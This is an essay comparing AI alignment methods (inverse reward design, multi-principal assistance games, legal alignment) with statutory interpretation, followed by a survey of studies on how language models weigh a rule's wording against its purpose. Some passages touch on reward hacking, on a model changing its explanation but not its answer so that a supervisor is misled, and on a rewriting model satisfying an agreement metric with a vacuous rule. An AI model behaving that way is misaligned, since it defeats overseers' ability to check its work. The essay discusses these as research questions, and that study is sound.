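Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the new maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that inferred a range of goals and planned cautiously avoided the lava far more often than robots that followed the proxy literally, even when they had no category for lava. Both kinds did worse when software first sorted all terrain into the known categories. The software sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal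 robots. The cautious robots had to infer the goal, and their uncertainty about it, from the sorted terrain. An official faces a similar problem when required to classify a drone as a vehicle or a bird before considering the rule's purpose.

### Where the comparison with judges fails

A robot that takes the proxy as its goal resembles a textualist judge, and one that infers the goal behind the proxy resembles a purposivist. The assumption that Alice chose sensibly resembles Hart and Sacks's presumption that legislators are reasonable.

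The comparison is unfair to textualists, though, because they read words in context. Few of them would defend the robot that drives into lava, which is a literalist. Kavanaugh would not apply a ban on vehicles to prams. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their own method to ordinary conversation, in which "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". Scalia made the same kind of inference in *King* when he argued that Congress knew how to say so when it wanted one kind of exchange to count as another.

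Compromise causes more trouble. Suppose half of a legislature wants to require firms with 20 or more employees to train workers, the other half wants the threshold to be 100, and they settle on 50. A program would look for a goal that makes 50 a sensible choice. It might conclude that the legislature thinks firms can afford training once they reach about that size, and then excuse a struggling firm with 60 employees. No member held that view, and excusing the firm would give the side that wanted 100 something it had failed to win. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes that the designer knows the true reward function "implicitly", but this legislature has no goal behind the number 50 for anyone to know.

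Legislatures also leave gaps on purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane destroys the crop. That gap is an oversight, which inverse reward design can handle. But parties may also leave a gap because they plan to renegotiate when they know more, expect a court to fill it, or want to protect private information. In those cases, a program may search for a missing term that the parties never agreed on.

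Treating a text as a flawed statement of its goal suits contracts better than statutes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that contract law generally aims to give the parties what they intended, while statutory law has no such agreed aim.

Better inference would not satisfy textualists, because they defend the enacted words on grounds of authority. Inverse reward design treats the proxy only as evidence, so a program with enough other evidence could ignore it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) goes further. It counts following a prompt to the letter while violating the user's intent as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer never wanted. That standard makes sense when a single user wrote the prompt. Applied to statutes, it would make Scalia's dissent in *King* reward hacking, but he thought the real offence was replacing the enacted words with an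 aim that was never enacted.

A programmer could partly answer this objection by using the inferred goal only to choose among meanings the words can have, as Hart and Sacks told judges to do. That would not settle the dispute in *King* over what "established by the State" could mean.

A reward function may also omit something legislators care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies rewards that depend only on the outcome. Members of Congress may also care who made the decision. If a president imposes exactly the tariffs Congress would have chosen, Congress has still lost the choice, but a reward of this kind would be the same as if Congress had set them itself.

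### Caution depends on the default

A program with a range of possible goals still has to choose an action. Suppose that leaving Tellico's gates open is worth 0, and that closing them is worth −3 if Congress wanted to save species at any cost and +4 under either of the other goals. With the chances in the table, closing them is worth about +0.7 on average, so a program that maximises the average closes them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend caution instead. Their robot picks the action whose worst result, under any goal it considers possible, is least bad. Closing the gates could be worth −3, so the robot leaves them open.

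If we instead measure every outcome against finishing the dam on schedule, stopping is worth either +3 or −4, and under the same cautious rule, TVA should finish it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the problem in an appendix. A cautious planner keeps choosing whichever option it scores as zero, its reference point, unless the alternative is better under every goal it considers possible. The researchers tried several reference points. Using the starting position makes an uncertain robot stay put. Using the behaviour that the proxy would have produced in the original environment worked best, probably because the new maps were so similar to the old one. For an official, the first amounts to doing nothing new and the second to carrying on as before. At Tellico these conflicted, because carrying on meant closing the dam's gates.

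A better reason for leaving the gates open is that Congress could have ordered TVA to close them a year later, but could not have brought the fish back if it had gone extinct. That argument depends on which mistakes can be reversed, so it doesn't matter which option someone calls the default.

Caution can also rule out good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold. An official who refused to apply old statutes to anything their drafters had not foreseen would likewise miss many good uses of them. The method also models a designer's errors as random, although legislators' errors can be systematic. Congress relied for years on TVA's outdated forecasts, and an agent that supplied those forecasts should not treat the resulting laws as independent evidence that the dam was worth building.

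### Asking a principal that answers by legislation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that handling a flawed goal would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. A designer like Alice can answer in a sentence, but Congress can normally give a binding answer only by getting a bill through both chambers and past the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a popular shortcut that let a single chamber cancel an agency's decision.

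In a sense, TVA asked Congress when it told the appropriations committees about the snail darter. The Supreme Court refused to treat the committees' reports as Congress's answer, and the rider that settled the matter came more than four years after TVA first raised it.

If Congress doesn't answer, the agent learns little, because most members may be content with the current reading, or they may dislike it but lack the votes to change it. If Congress does answer, its membership may have changed since it passed the law, as it would have in *King*. The answer then has full authority but is poor evidence of what the earlier Congress wanted.

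A new statute is another proxy for the legislature's goals. The rider settled what TVA should do about one dam but gave no rule for the next one. The amendments of 1978 were more informative, because Congress rejected both the old "practicable" wording and an absolute rule. A program could add them to its evidence, but it would again have to infer which cases members had in mind.

An agent that asks Congress should also choose its proposals carefully, since the choice can decide the result, as with the school bills. It should report the conflict to both parties in both chambers, set out several alternatives rather than one convenient bill, and explain what will happen if Congress does nothing. Congress can also name someone to answer on its behalf, as it did with the exemption committee. This is faster, but the answer then depends on the standard Congress sets. At Tellico, that standard led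 the committee to decide based on the dam's economics rather than the fish.

### Members who have reasons to exaggerate

Asking the legislators one by one would be quicker, if they could be trusted to answer honestly. Researchers usually study the problem of inferring goals as an assistance game, in which a person knows what she wants and a machine has to work it out from what she does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) still uses the standard version, in which one person receives the same reward as the assistant and so has no reason to mislead it.

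*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to several people who want different things. The machine tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the total, while each person cares only about their own. This gives each person a reason to misrepresent what they want.

Suppose a program sets the share of a budget that goes to schools by averaging what three members ask for. They want 60, 40 and 30 per cent, so honest requests average about 43. If the first member asks for 100 instead, the average rises to about 57, close to the 60 she wants. She would have to ask for 110 per cent to reach 60, so 100 is her best lie. A second paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that people can exploit a common form of inverse reinforcement learning in much the same way, and that a computer can quickly find the best lie.

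Whether lying helps a person depends on other people's tastes. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues simulated two people on a small grid, with a machine that learned from both their routes. One person did best by taking her honest route when her partner's tastes were close to hers and a misleading route when they were very different.

This is hard to fix. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care mainly about what the machine does later, and its method involves no chance. To give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, the method must either limit the result to two possibilities or let one person choose. Allowing some randomness helps only a little.

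Lying becomes less attractive when the demonstration itself has consequences. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a lie loses at least one point during the demonstration and gains at most ten afterwards. Nobody will then lie if they care more than ten times as much about the demonstration as about what follows. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues also studied a vote among three people with three options. A third of possible preferences were open to manipulation when the vote had no direct consequences for the voter, compared with a ninth when those consequences mattered as much as the outcome.

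Some insincere votes do hurt the members of Congress who cast them. Riker argues that northern Democrats supported the Powell Amendment because their constituents would have punished them for opposing it. But this pressure makes members vote as their constituents want, which is not always what the members themselves want.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same weakness in methods for training models on human ratings. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can ruin the result by exaggerating about something nobody cares about. The paper also proves that any method that never rewards lying will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. With the 535 members of Congress as raters, that is less than 0.2 per cent.

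Their remedy uses medians, which are harder to move than averages. In the schools example, the median request is 40 per cent, and it stays at 40 when the first member exaggerates. With enough good data, the remedy leaves raters with only a small incentive to lie and comes close to the best result. But the proof assumes that a policy can set each feature independently, which isn't true of a budget. In the three-member legislature from the debt limit example, the median budget has $100 billion of spending, $70 billion of taxes and $20 billion of borrowing, the same impossible combination that majority voting produced.

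Members may also differ in how much they reveal. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models people who decide how much to tell an AI that will represent them, when telling it more is burdensome. People who disagree compete to reveal more, while those who agree rely on each other to provide the information. An AI that polled a legislature might therefore get too much information from members in a dispute and too little from a majority that agrees.

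*The Alignment Game* (2025) describes a model with two parties in which neither can gain by lying. This result is encouraging, but satisfying two parties is much easier than satisfying the 535 members of Congress.

### Learning values from the law itself

A designer could rely on laws the legislature has already passed instead of questioning its members. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that AI developers should learn what society values mainly from law. The usual alternatives are surveys, paid raters and the developers' own beliefs, none of which provides an authoritative way to combine people's preferences. Nay admits that law partly reflects who held power and does not perfectly combine citizens' preferences, but considers it the most legitimate source available.

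This is a good argument about legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the values in the law fit together. Nay writes that law can do this job "if properly parsed", and the Tellico record shows how hard that condition is to meet. A program that learned its values from *Hill* would infer that Americans ranked a three-inch fish above a $78 million dam. Fifteen months later it would have to learn the opposite about the same dam. Nay could reply that courts supply a verifiable answer in each case, even if the answers don't fit together. That is enough for a program that has to obey the law, but not for one that must generalise from those answers to a new case.

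In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo looks to legal theory for help with that step. He compares precedent to an AI model's training data, since judges and models both extend patterns from the past to new cases. When several extensions fit equally well, judges and models need another way to choose between them. Caputo pairs two ways of choosing with two ways of training AI.

The first comes from Dworkin, who wanted judges to find the principles that best explain and justify the law as a whole. Caputo links this to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model checks its own answers against a written list of principles. The second comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who stresses that people can agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on why. Caputo links this to training a model on a collection of decided cases.

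Sunstein's approach suits a legislature better because it requires much less coherence. Northern Democrats and Republicans could agree to adopt the Powell Amendment even if some wanted integrated schools and others wanted no bill. But people who agree only on results may disagree about the next case, and then the collection provides no answer. Dworkin's approach always provides one, but when Congress has enacted conflicting laws, the principle that reconciles them may come from the judge, or from the company that wrote the list.

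The broadest proposal, in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), is to use law as a source of rules for AI to follow, as a source of methods for interpreting instructions, and as a model for relationships such as that between principal and agent. For example, an agent must sometimes ask its principal for clarification, and an AI could have the same duty.

Kolt and colleagues accept that law is often ambiguous, inconsistent and contested. They reply that every set of rules in ordinary language has these faults, including the documents that AI companies now write for their models, and that lawyers at least have precedents, canons and rules about rules to deal with them. The comparison with company documents is persuasive, but they leave the choice between textualism and purposivism to the designer. Two AI systems whose designers chose differently could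 have disagreed in 2015 about whether people in 34 states were entitled to tax credits, and both could have been called legally aligned.

In their own example, which is easier, an AI interprets an instruction to "respect privacy" by looking at similar cases and at the instruction's purpose. A company that wrote the instruction probably had a purpose and can clarify it the same day. This technique is less reliable for a statute that two hostile parties wrote together.

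Kolt and colleagues also defend law as a "lower bound", a minimum that AI systems should meet whatever else they do. That claim requires less coherence in the law than Nay's does, because a shopping assistant can avoid fraud and theft without knowing what Congress ultimately wants. The assistant can usually obey prohibitions by doing nothing, but officials often can't comply that way because statutes also order them to act. If the Treasury reached the debt limit and ran out of cash, borrowing more would break the debt limit and doing nothing would break the spending laws, so an AI working there would have no lawful minimum to meet.

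Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that help write the law could end up shaping the rules meant to control them. Such systems could also corrupt the evidence about what legislators want. If a program drafts a bill and members pass it with few changes, the program may later treat its own wording as evidence of the members' values, even though some of them may never have read it.

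## How language models choose between a rule's words and its purpose

Kolt and colleagues leave designers to choose between textualism and purposivism, but most people who ask a language model to apply a rule never make that choice. The model then interprets the rule according to tendencies it acquired in training. Several research teams have measured these tendencies, some by giving models short rules and everyday cases, and others by giving them the same case files that judges had worked from in earlier experiments.

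### Fifty-six rules and five models

Anthropic has trained its Claude models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rewrote 56 of these principles as commands. For instance, an instruction to prefer the response that most encourages freedom and equality became a command to encourage them. The researchers then took real conversations between people and chatbots and asked five other models whether the chatbot's reply complied with each command. These models were mid-sized versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download.

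The researchers measured disagreement as entropy. If p is the share of judges who answer yes, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With five judges, this is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent of them. One required a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". The disagreement is unsurprising because the equality rule, for example, doesn't specify how to judge a response when the subject never comes up, such as when a chatbot explains a spreadsheet formula.

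To find out how the models read rules by default, He and colleagues asked each model the same questions with no advice on interpretation, with advice to read the rule narrowly, and with advice to read it broadly. They kept the cases in which the two pieces of advice produced opposite answers, and checked which one the unadvised answer matched. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, but the tendency varied by rule. Most of the models read a ban on offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly, while broad readings dominated for a duty to minimise existential risks.

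The models usually agreed more when they were told which method of interpretation to use. The study used twelve methods, ten of them adapted from canons in a handbook by Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no method to follow. But no method worked for every rule. Most of the twelve helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only one settled more disagreements than it created on the rule about humanity's benefit. The canon against adding cases that the text leaves out greatly reduced disagreement about the assumptions rule but increased it for the humanity rule.

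Allowing fewer methods can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues reason that it can only reduce disagreement. Their claim is true if every judge adopts one method and applies it in the same way. But suppose ten of twelve methods lead to yes and two to no, which gives an entropy of 0.65. If a court then permits only four methods, two from each side, the entropy rises to 1.

The results could also tempt an official to choose, for each statute, whichever canon makes the models agree. Although the canons predate the dispute, the official would be choosing among them after it began.

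### Rewriting rules until the readers agree

When its agents disagree about a statute, a legislature can amend it, and an agency can issue a clearer regulation. He and colleagues automated this kind of revision for five rules. This time a single model, Qwen 2.5, judged each conversation once under each of twelve methods of interpretation. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that made the twelve judgments agree. In one version they prompted the smaller model with examples of contentious conversations. In another they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the judgments and for staying close to the original wording.

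The table shows shortened versions of the best revisions, with the average entropy over 5,000 conversations that the researchers kept out of the rewriting.

| The response originally had to | After revision it had to | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
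| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turned a duty to do something into a duty to refrain, which probably explains much of the improvement. Readers can argue about whether a lasagne recipe "opposes" torture, but it plainly does not promote torture. They agree more because the revised rule requires less. The last two revisions look almost the same as the originals, and it is unclear why they made such a difference.

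Low entropy also doesn't show that the judges reached the answer the rule's author wanted, because entropy is 0 whether they all answer yes or all answer no. A rule that every response automatically satisfies would get a perfect score. The prompted rewriter produced a rule nearly as useless when it replaced the duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity with a duty to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

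He and colleagues asked seven people whether the revisions had substantially changed the meaning. The prompted rewriter failed this check, while the trained ones mostly passed, and a majority of the seven accepted each revision in the table. This test is more lenient than a court's reading would be. In the Tellico case, the Supreme Court gave great weight to Congress having dropped the word "practicable" from an otherwise similar duty. A court would surely notice the difference between opposing torture and merely not promoting it.

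An agency that rewrote a statute this way might therefore be amending it or settling a question that Congress left open on purpose. He and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness can be valuable and that their method does not guarantee fidelity to the rulemaker's intent. The method would be safest if used to warn a bill's sponsors about ambiguity. If twelve reasonable ways of reading a draft produce different answers, the sponsors should know before the vote, while they can still decide whether they want the ambiguity.

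### Models in the place of judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The defendant was a senior officer who had supported an army that committed war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Participants received either a precedent that required this proof, which favoured overturning his conviction, or one that did not. The officer was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. On the experiment's assumptions, his attitude should not have affected the decision.

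The clearest test came when the precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did about 91 per cent of the students but only about 40 per cent of the judges. GPT-4o and the students behaved like what lawyers call formalists, who decide strictly by legal rules. The judges behaved like realists, who think judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy.

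GPT-4o was less faithful to precedent than that label suggests, though. When the precedent pointed to overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it in roughly three-quarters of runs, compared with 98 per cent when the precedent supported the conviction. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, which the model may have learned because appeals courts usually affirm. Their precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a formalist was free to disagree with them.

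Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them. They also gave it an article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide the same case, and asked how each would rule on the officer. GPT-4o predicted two votes to uphold the conviction, two to overturn it and one abstention. But when they told it to adopt each philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. In the realist role, it gave moral and practical reasons for following the precedent.

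If a supervisor tries to control a model by telling it to be a purposivist, the model may change its explanation but keep its answer. A supervisor who read only the explanation would think the instruction had worked.

GPT-4o did become sensitive to the defendant's character when Posner and Saran asked it to act as a legal scholar and evaluate the lower court's decision. They regard this as bringing the model closer to the judges. As they describe the result, however, GPT-4o was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did. The result is better evidence that the assigned role affects the model's answers than that the model had learned to be humane.

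They then repeated the experiment with newer models and different randomness settings. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent, and sympathy did not affect its decisions, but the defendant's character influenced Llama 4 Scout's decisions. GPT-4.1 tended to decide against precedent at one randomness setting and followed it at another. Some of these models could read the whole case file, whereas GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents. The summaries may have left out some subtle cues about the defendant.

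### A car accident in Kansas

An appeal over war crimes is not typical work for a judge, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had ruled on an ordinary car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and similar harm. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so each judge had to decide which state's law applied.

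The answer depended on where the court sat. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a clear rule. A South Dakota court had to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use that state's law. Lawyers call such a test a standard because it leaves more to judgment. The original researchers thought precedent pointed to the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two people deserved more sympathy, which produced eight versions of the case.

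GPT-5 gave the answer the designers considered correct in all 200 of its runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50 each. Sympathy had no significant effect on any of the models. When Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was part of an experiment and should consider sympathy, its results did not change.

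GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent, getting every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. It seems to have applied the law of the shared home state in every case, whatever the court's own rule required. Someone who saw only the average might wrongly think that the model was guessing.

The judges' errors also had a pattern, in that they applied the cap too rarely. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, but according to the designers' answers it should have applied in 46 per cent. The gap was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation and used the freedom the standard gave them.

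These may not have been errors. Under South Dakota's test, judges consider where the injury and the careless conduct occurred, where the people lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, and considered the shared home state trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran read the materials and are not sure that this choice was wrong. If it was lawful, the headline figures overstate GPT-5's advantage over the judges. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

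The South Dakota cases are more interesting for an agent of a legislature because they involve a standard, which gives the decision-maker some discretion, much as Congress does when it leaves a question to an agency. GPT-5 chose the shared home state in all 100 of its South Dakota runs, in effect replacing the standard with a rule. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this kind of behaviour ambiguity collapse. A model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally choose. They accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. But people can usually identify and challenge an official who picks one, while a model may apply its choice to thousands of cases before anyone notices it made one.

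A single model used throughout an agency would at least treat similar cases alike, which 61 judges did not. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the lawmaker used a standard. If the lawmaker wanted officials to be able to respond to unusual facts, uniform answers would defeat that purpose.

Posner and Saran doubt that the models' formalism makes them better judges. In their study of the war crimes appeal, they argue that if it did, law students would be better judges than professionals, which they find implausible. This argument is too broad, because students could be better at one part of the job, such as following a precedent they dislike, and still be worse at the rest.

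Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested more directly how models weigh law against justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. Prompts to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made the models somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

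A single word in the instructions can affect a model's decision more than anything in the case. If an agency instructs a model to "apply the statute", the model may overlook a hardship that any official would have raised with a supervisor, but if the agency requests a fair result, the model may overlook the statute. Legislatures rarely want either extreme. Powell took a middle position in his Tellico dissent, arguing that common sense should decide only where the text leaves room for it.

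### Guide dogs and parrots

A purposivist judge asks what the legislature was trying to achieve, not which side deserves sympathy or which outcome is just. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) come closest to testing for this kind of reasoning. They gave people and models simple rules, along with the reasons for them, and asked whether somebody had broken the rule.

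In one example, a restaurant forbids dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A man who brings in a well-behaved guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a woman who brings in a squawking parrot does the reverse. Other cases violate both or neither. Because each case changes only one thing at a time, the researchers could measure how much the wording and the purpose each contributed to the answer.

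The first experiment tested 115 people and four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. The people and models rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that someone had broken a rule. The rule's text and its purpose both affected the ratings of people and models. Violating the text raised people's ratings by about three points and the models' by between 2.6 and 4.2. Violating the purpose raised the models' ratings by between 1.7 and 3.2 points.

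Models might have memorised such examples, since the originals were on the internet. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new cases after the models' training had ended. They expected the same results, but people and every model gave slightly less weight to the text in the new cases. Memorisation seems unlikely to explain a shift that the researchers had not predicted.

The models differed considerably when a rule's text and purpose conflicted. In a later experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus found a breach in 89 to 98 per cent of cases that violated only the text, such as the guide dog's, and in 18 to 24 per cent of those that violated only the purpose. The figures for Gemini Pro were 54 to 70 per cent and 46 to 49 per cent.

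The ranges reflect a test of time pressure. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who must wait fifteen seconds give more weight to its text. Nunes and colleagues told the models about these limits, although this could not change how long a model had. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 rightly ignored them. Two newer and smaller models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, showed the same pattern as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 showed the reverse, giving more weight to purpose when told to wait. A remark about time limits could therefore change how some models read an unrelated rule.

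The most recent experiment used models available by early July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. This time the researchers actually varied how much the models reasoned before answering. All the models still responded to both text and purpose, and for most of them extra reasoning made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 became a little less textualist, with the effect of a breach of the text on its answers falling by about an eighth between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. People, by contrast, become more textualist when given more time.

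We learn more about the models' grasp of purpose from these experiments than from those with judges, but the purpose here is easy to find. The restaurant has one owner, who has one reason and states it. The judges in *King* had to choose among several purposes. A model that can apply a stated purpose may still have no good way to choose between two that Congress never ranked.

The models' answers also varied less than people's, even after Nunes and colleagues adjusted the settings to make them vary more. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings was 1.16 for people and about 0.57 to 0.70 for the models. Asking one model the same question a hundred times would probably overestimate how much a hundred legislators would agree on how to read a bill.

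### Asking the same question in other words

Textualists want to know what words mean to ordinary readers, and some judges have wondered whether language models could help them find out. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models should reflect how people generally use words because they learn from a very wide range of writing, from novels to gossip.

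In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 insurance claims. They put each claim to 15 models in nine wordings that should all have led to the same decision. One asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the options, asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Answers were consistent across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim.

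That figure makes the models look worse than they were. One of the wordings asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which confuses people as well. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same decision in at least eight of the nine wordings for about half of the claims. But simpler changes in wording also had large effects. The share of claims that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama approved changed by 46 percentage points when the researchers asked whether it agreed that the customer was *not* covered, rather than covered.

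Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same claims. The best result came from GPT-4 with the plainest wording, whose probabilities predicted the majority's view 83 per cent of the time, using a cut-off chosen with knowledge of the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

One of GPT-4's worst errors concerned an artist who filled her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures. The tub cracked, and the paint ruined her floor and walls. Her insurance policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water" from an internal source. GPT-4 read this wording less literally than most people did. It strongly favoured paying, but only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered her.

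This study tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so it is poor evidence about the models of 2026. Later tests found more stable answers. GPT-5 gave the same rulings on the car accident when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions. When Nunes and colleagues changed the instructions and reversed the rating scale for four newer models, the models' answers still correlated closely with people's (median 0.91). The wording did change the size of the effects, though, and neither study used negated and reversed questions as demanding as Purushothama's.

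Even small effects of wording matter when somebody has an interest in the answer. A lawyer could try nine wordings and show the court only the one that helped. An agency could do the same when it wants a statute to permit something. The obvious safeguard is to choose several wordings before anyone sees an answer, run them all and report every result.

Even a perfectly stable model would not end the argument over ordinary meaning. Pruss and Allen (2025) contend in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that interpreting and applying legal terms always involves value judgments. They also object that a crowd's understanding of a word has no democratic authority, however accurately a model reports it. A textualist could answer that the enacted words have that authority and that evidence of usage only helps to explain them. But someone must still decide whose usage counts and from what year, and much of the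 justices' disagreement in *Bostock* was over these questions.

### Broad readers and strict judges

Posner and Saran found that models apply the law strictly, while He and colleagues found that models read rules broadly. The results are compatible because the two experiments gave the models different choices.

| Study | Choice the models faced | What most of them did |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Read a vague principle broadly or narrowly | Leaned towards broad readings |
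| Posner and Saran, car accident | Follow the legal test or favour the sympathetic side | Followed the test, the newest models always |
| Katz and Zamir | Follow the law or do justice | Did whichever the prompt named |
| Nunes and colleagues | Go by a rule's wording or its stated purpose | Used both, with more weight on the wording |

The breadth of a reading doesn't show whether it rests on a rule's words or its purpose, although He and colleagues present their broad reading as a counterpart of purposivism and their narrow reading as a counterpart of textualism. In *Bostock*, Gorsuch defended his reading of the Civil Rights Act on the words alone, yet it protected more people than Alito's. A purposivist who lets an ambulance into a park that bans vehicles reads the ban more narrowly than a literalist would. So a model can apply vague principles to many cases and still be a strict formalist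 when it has a clear legal test to apply.

The prompts also differed. He and colleagues gave each model one sentence, without precedents or arguments, and asked for a yes or no. Posner and Saran assigned it the role of a judge and supplied briefs from both sides, along with the cases they cited. A model given that much material is less dependent on its default tendencies. The role may also have mattered, since GPT-4o responded differently to the war crimes appeal when assigned the role of a scholar.

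Differences between models may explain some of the rest. He and colleagues tested none of the models that Posner and Saran used in either of their experiments. In Posner and Saran's results, the newest models followed the designers' answer most closely, but we can't infer from this how broadly they would read a vague principle. An easy way to test that would be to give GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro the 56 rules.

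These findings don't show how a model would have decided *King*. Both sides in that case made statutory arguments, one from a phrase and the other from the rest of the Act, and neither asked the Court to put sympathy above the law. The restaurant experiment suggests that most models would take both kinds of argument seriously and give slightly more weight to the words. The experiment used a rule about dogs, so it would be rash to predict more than that.

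### When the lawmaker's own rules conflict

Few of these tests include a lawmaker whose own acts conflict, as Congress's did over Tellico and would at the debt limit. He and colleagues tested every rule separately. The restaurant example had one rule, and each insurance claim depended on one clause. The car accident case comes closest, because Kansas and Nebraska law conflicted. But those laws came from different legislatures, and the court's state had a test for choosing between them. An official facing the debt limit would have no such test for choosing among three conflicting laws from the same Congress.

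The documents that AI companies write for their models also contain conflicting principles. He et al. point out that the principle of being as helpful as possible to the user often conflicts with principles about safety. A preference for whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run" can conflict with respect for people's privacy and independence. Some of these conflicts come from combining the views of many authors. In one project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organisers filtered out many such conflicts, but some remained.

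The original method of training on a constitution hides these conflicts. The model criticises each response using one randomly chosen principle, which may be helpfulness one time and caution the next, so it never has to choose between them. Training on thousands of these separate judgments produces some balance between the principles that nobody wrote down or voted for. Congress does something similar when one committee writes a law protecting species and another funds a dam, leaving others to discover the conflict.

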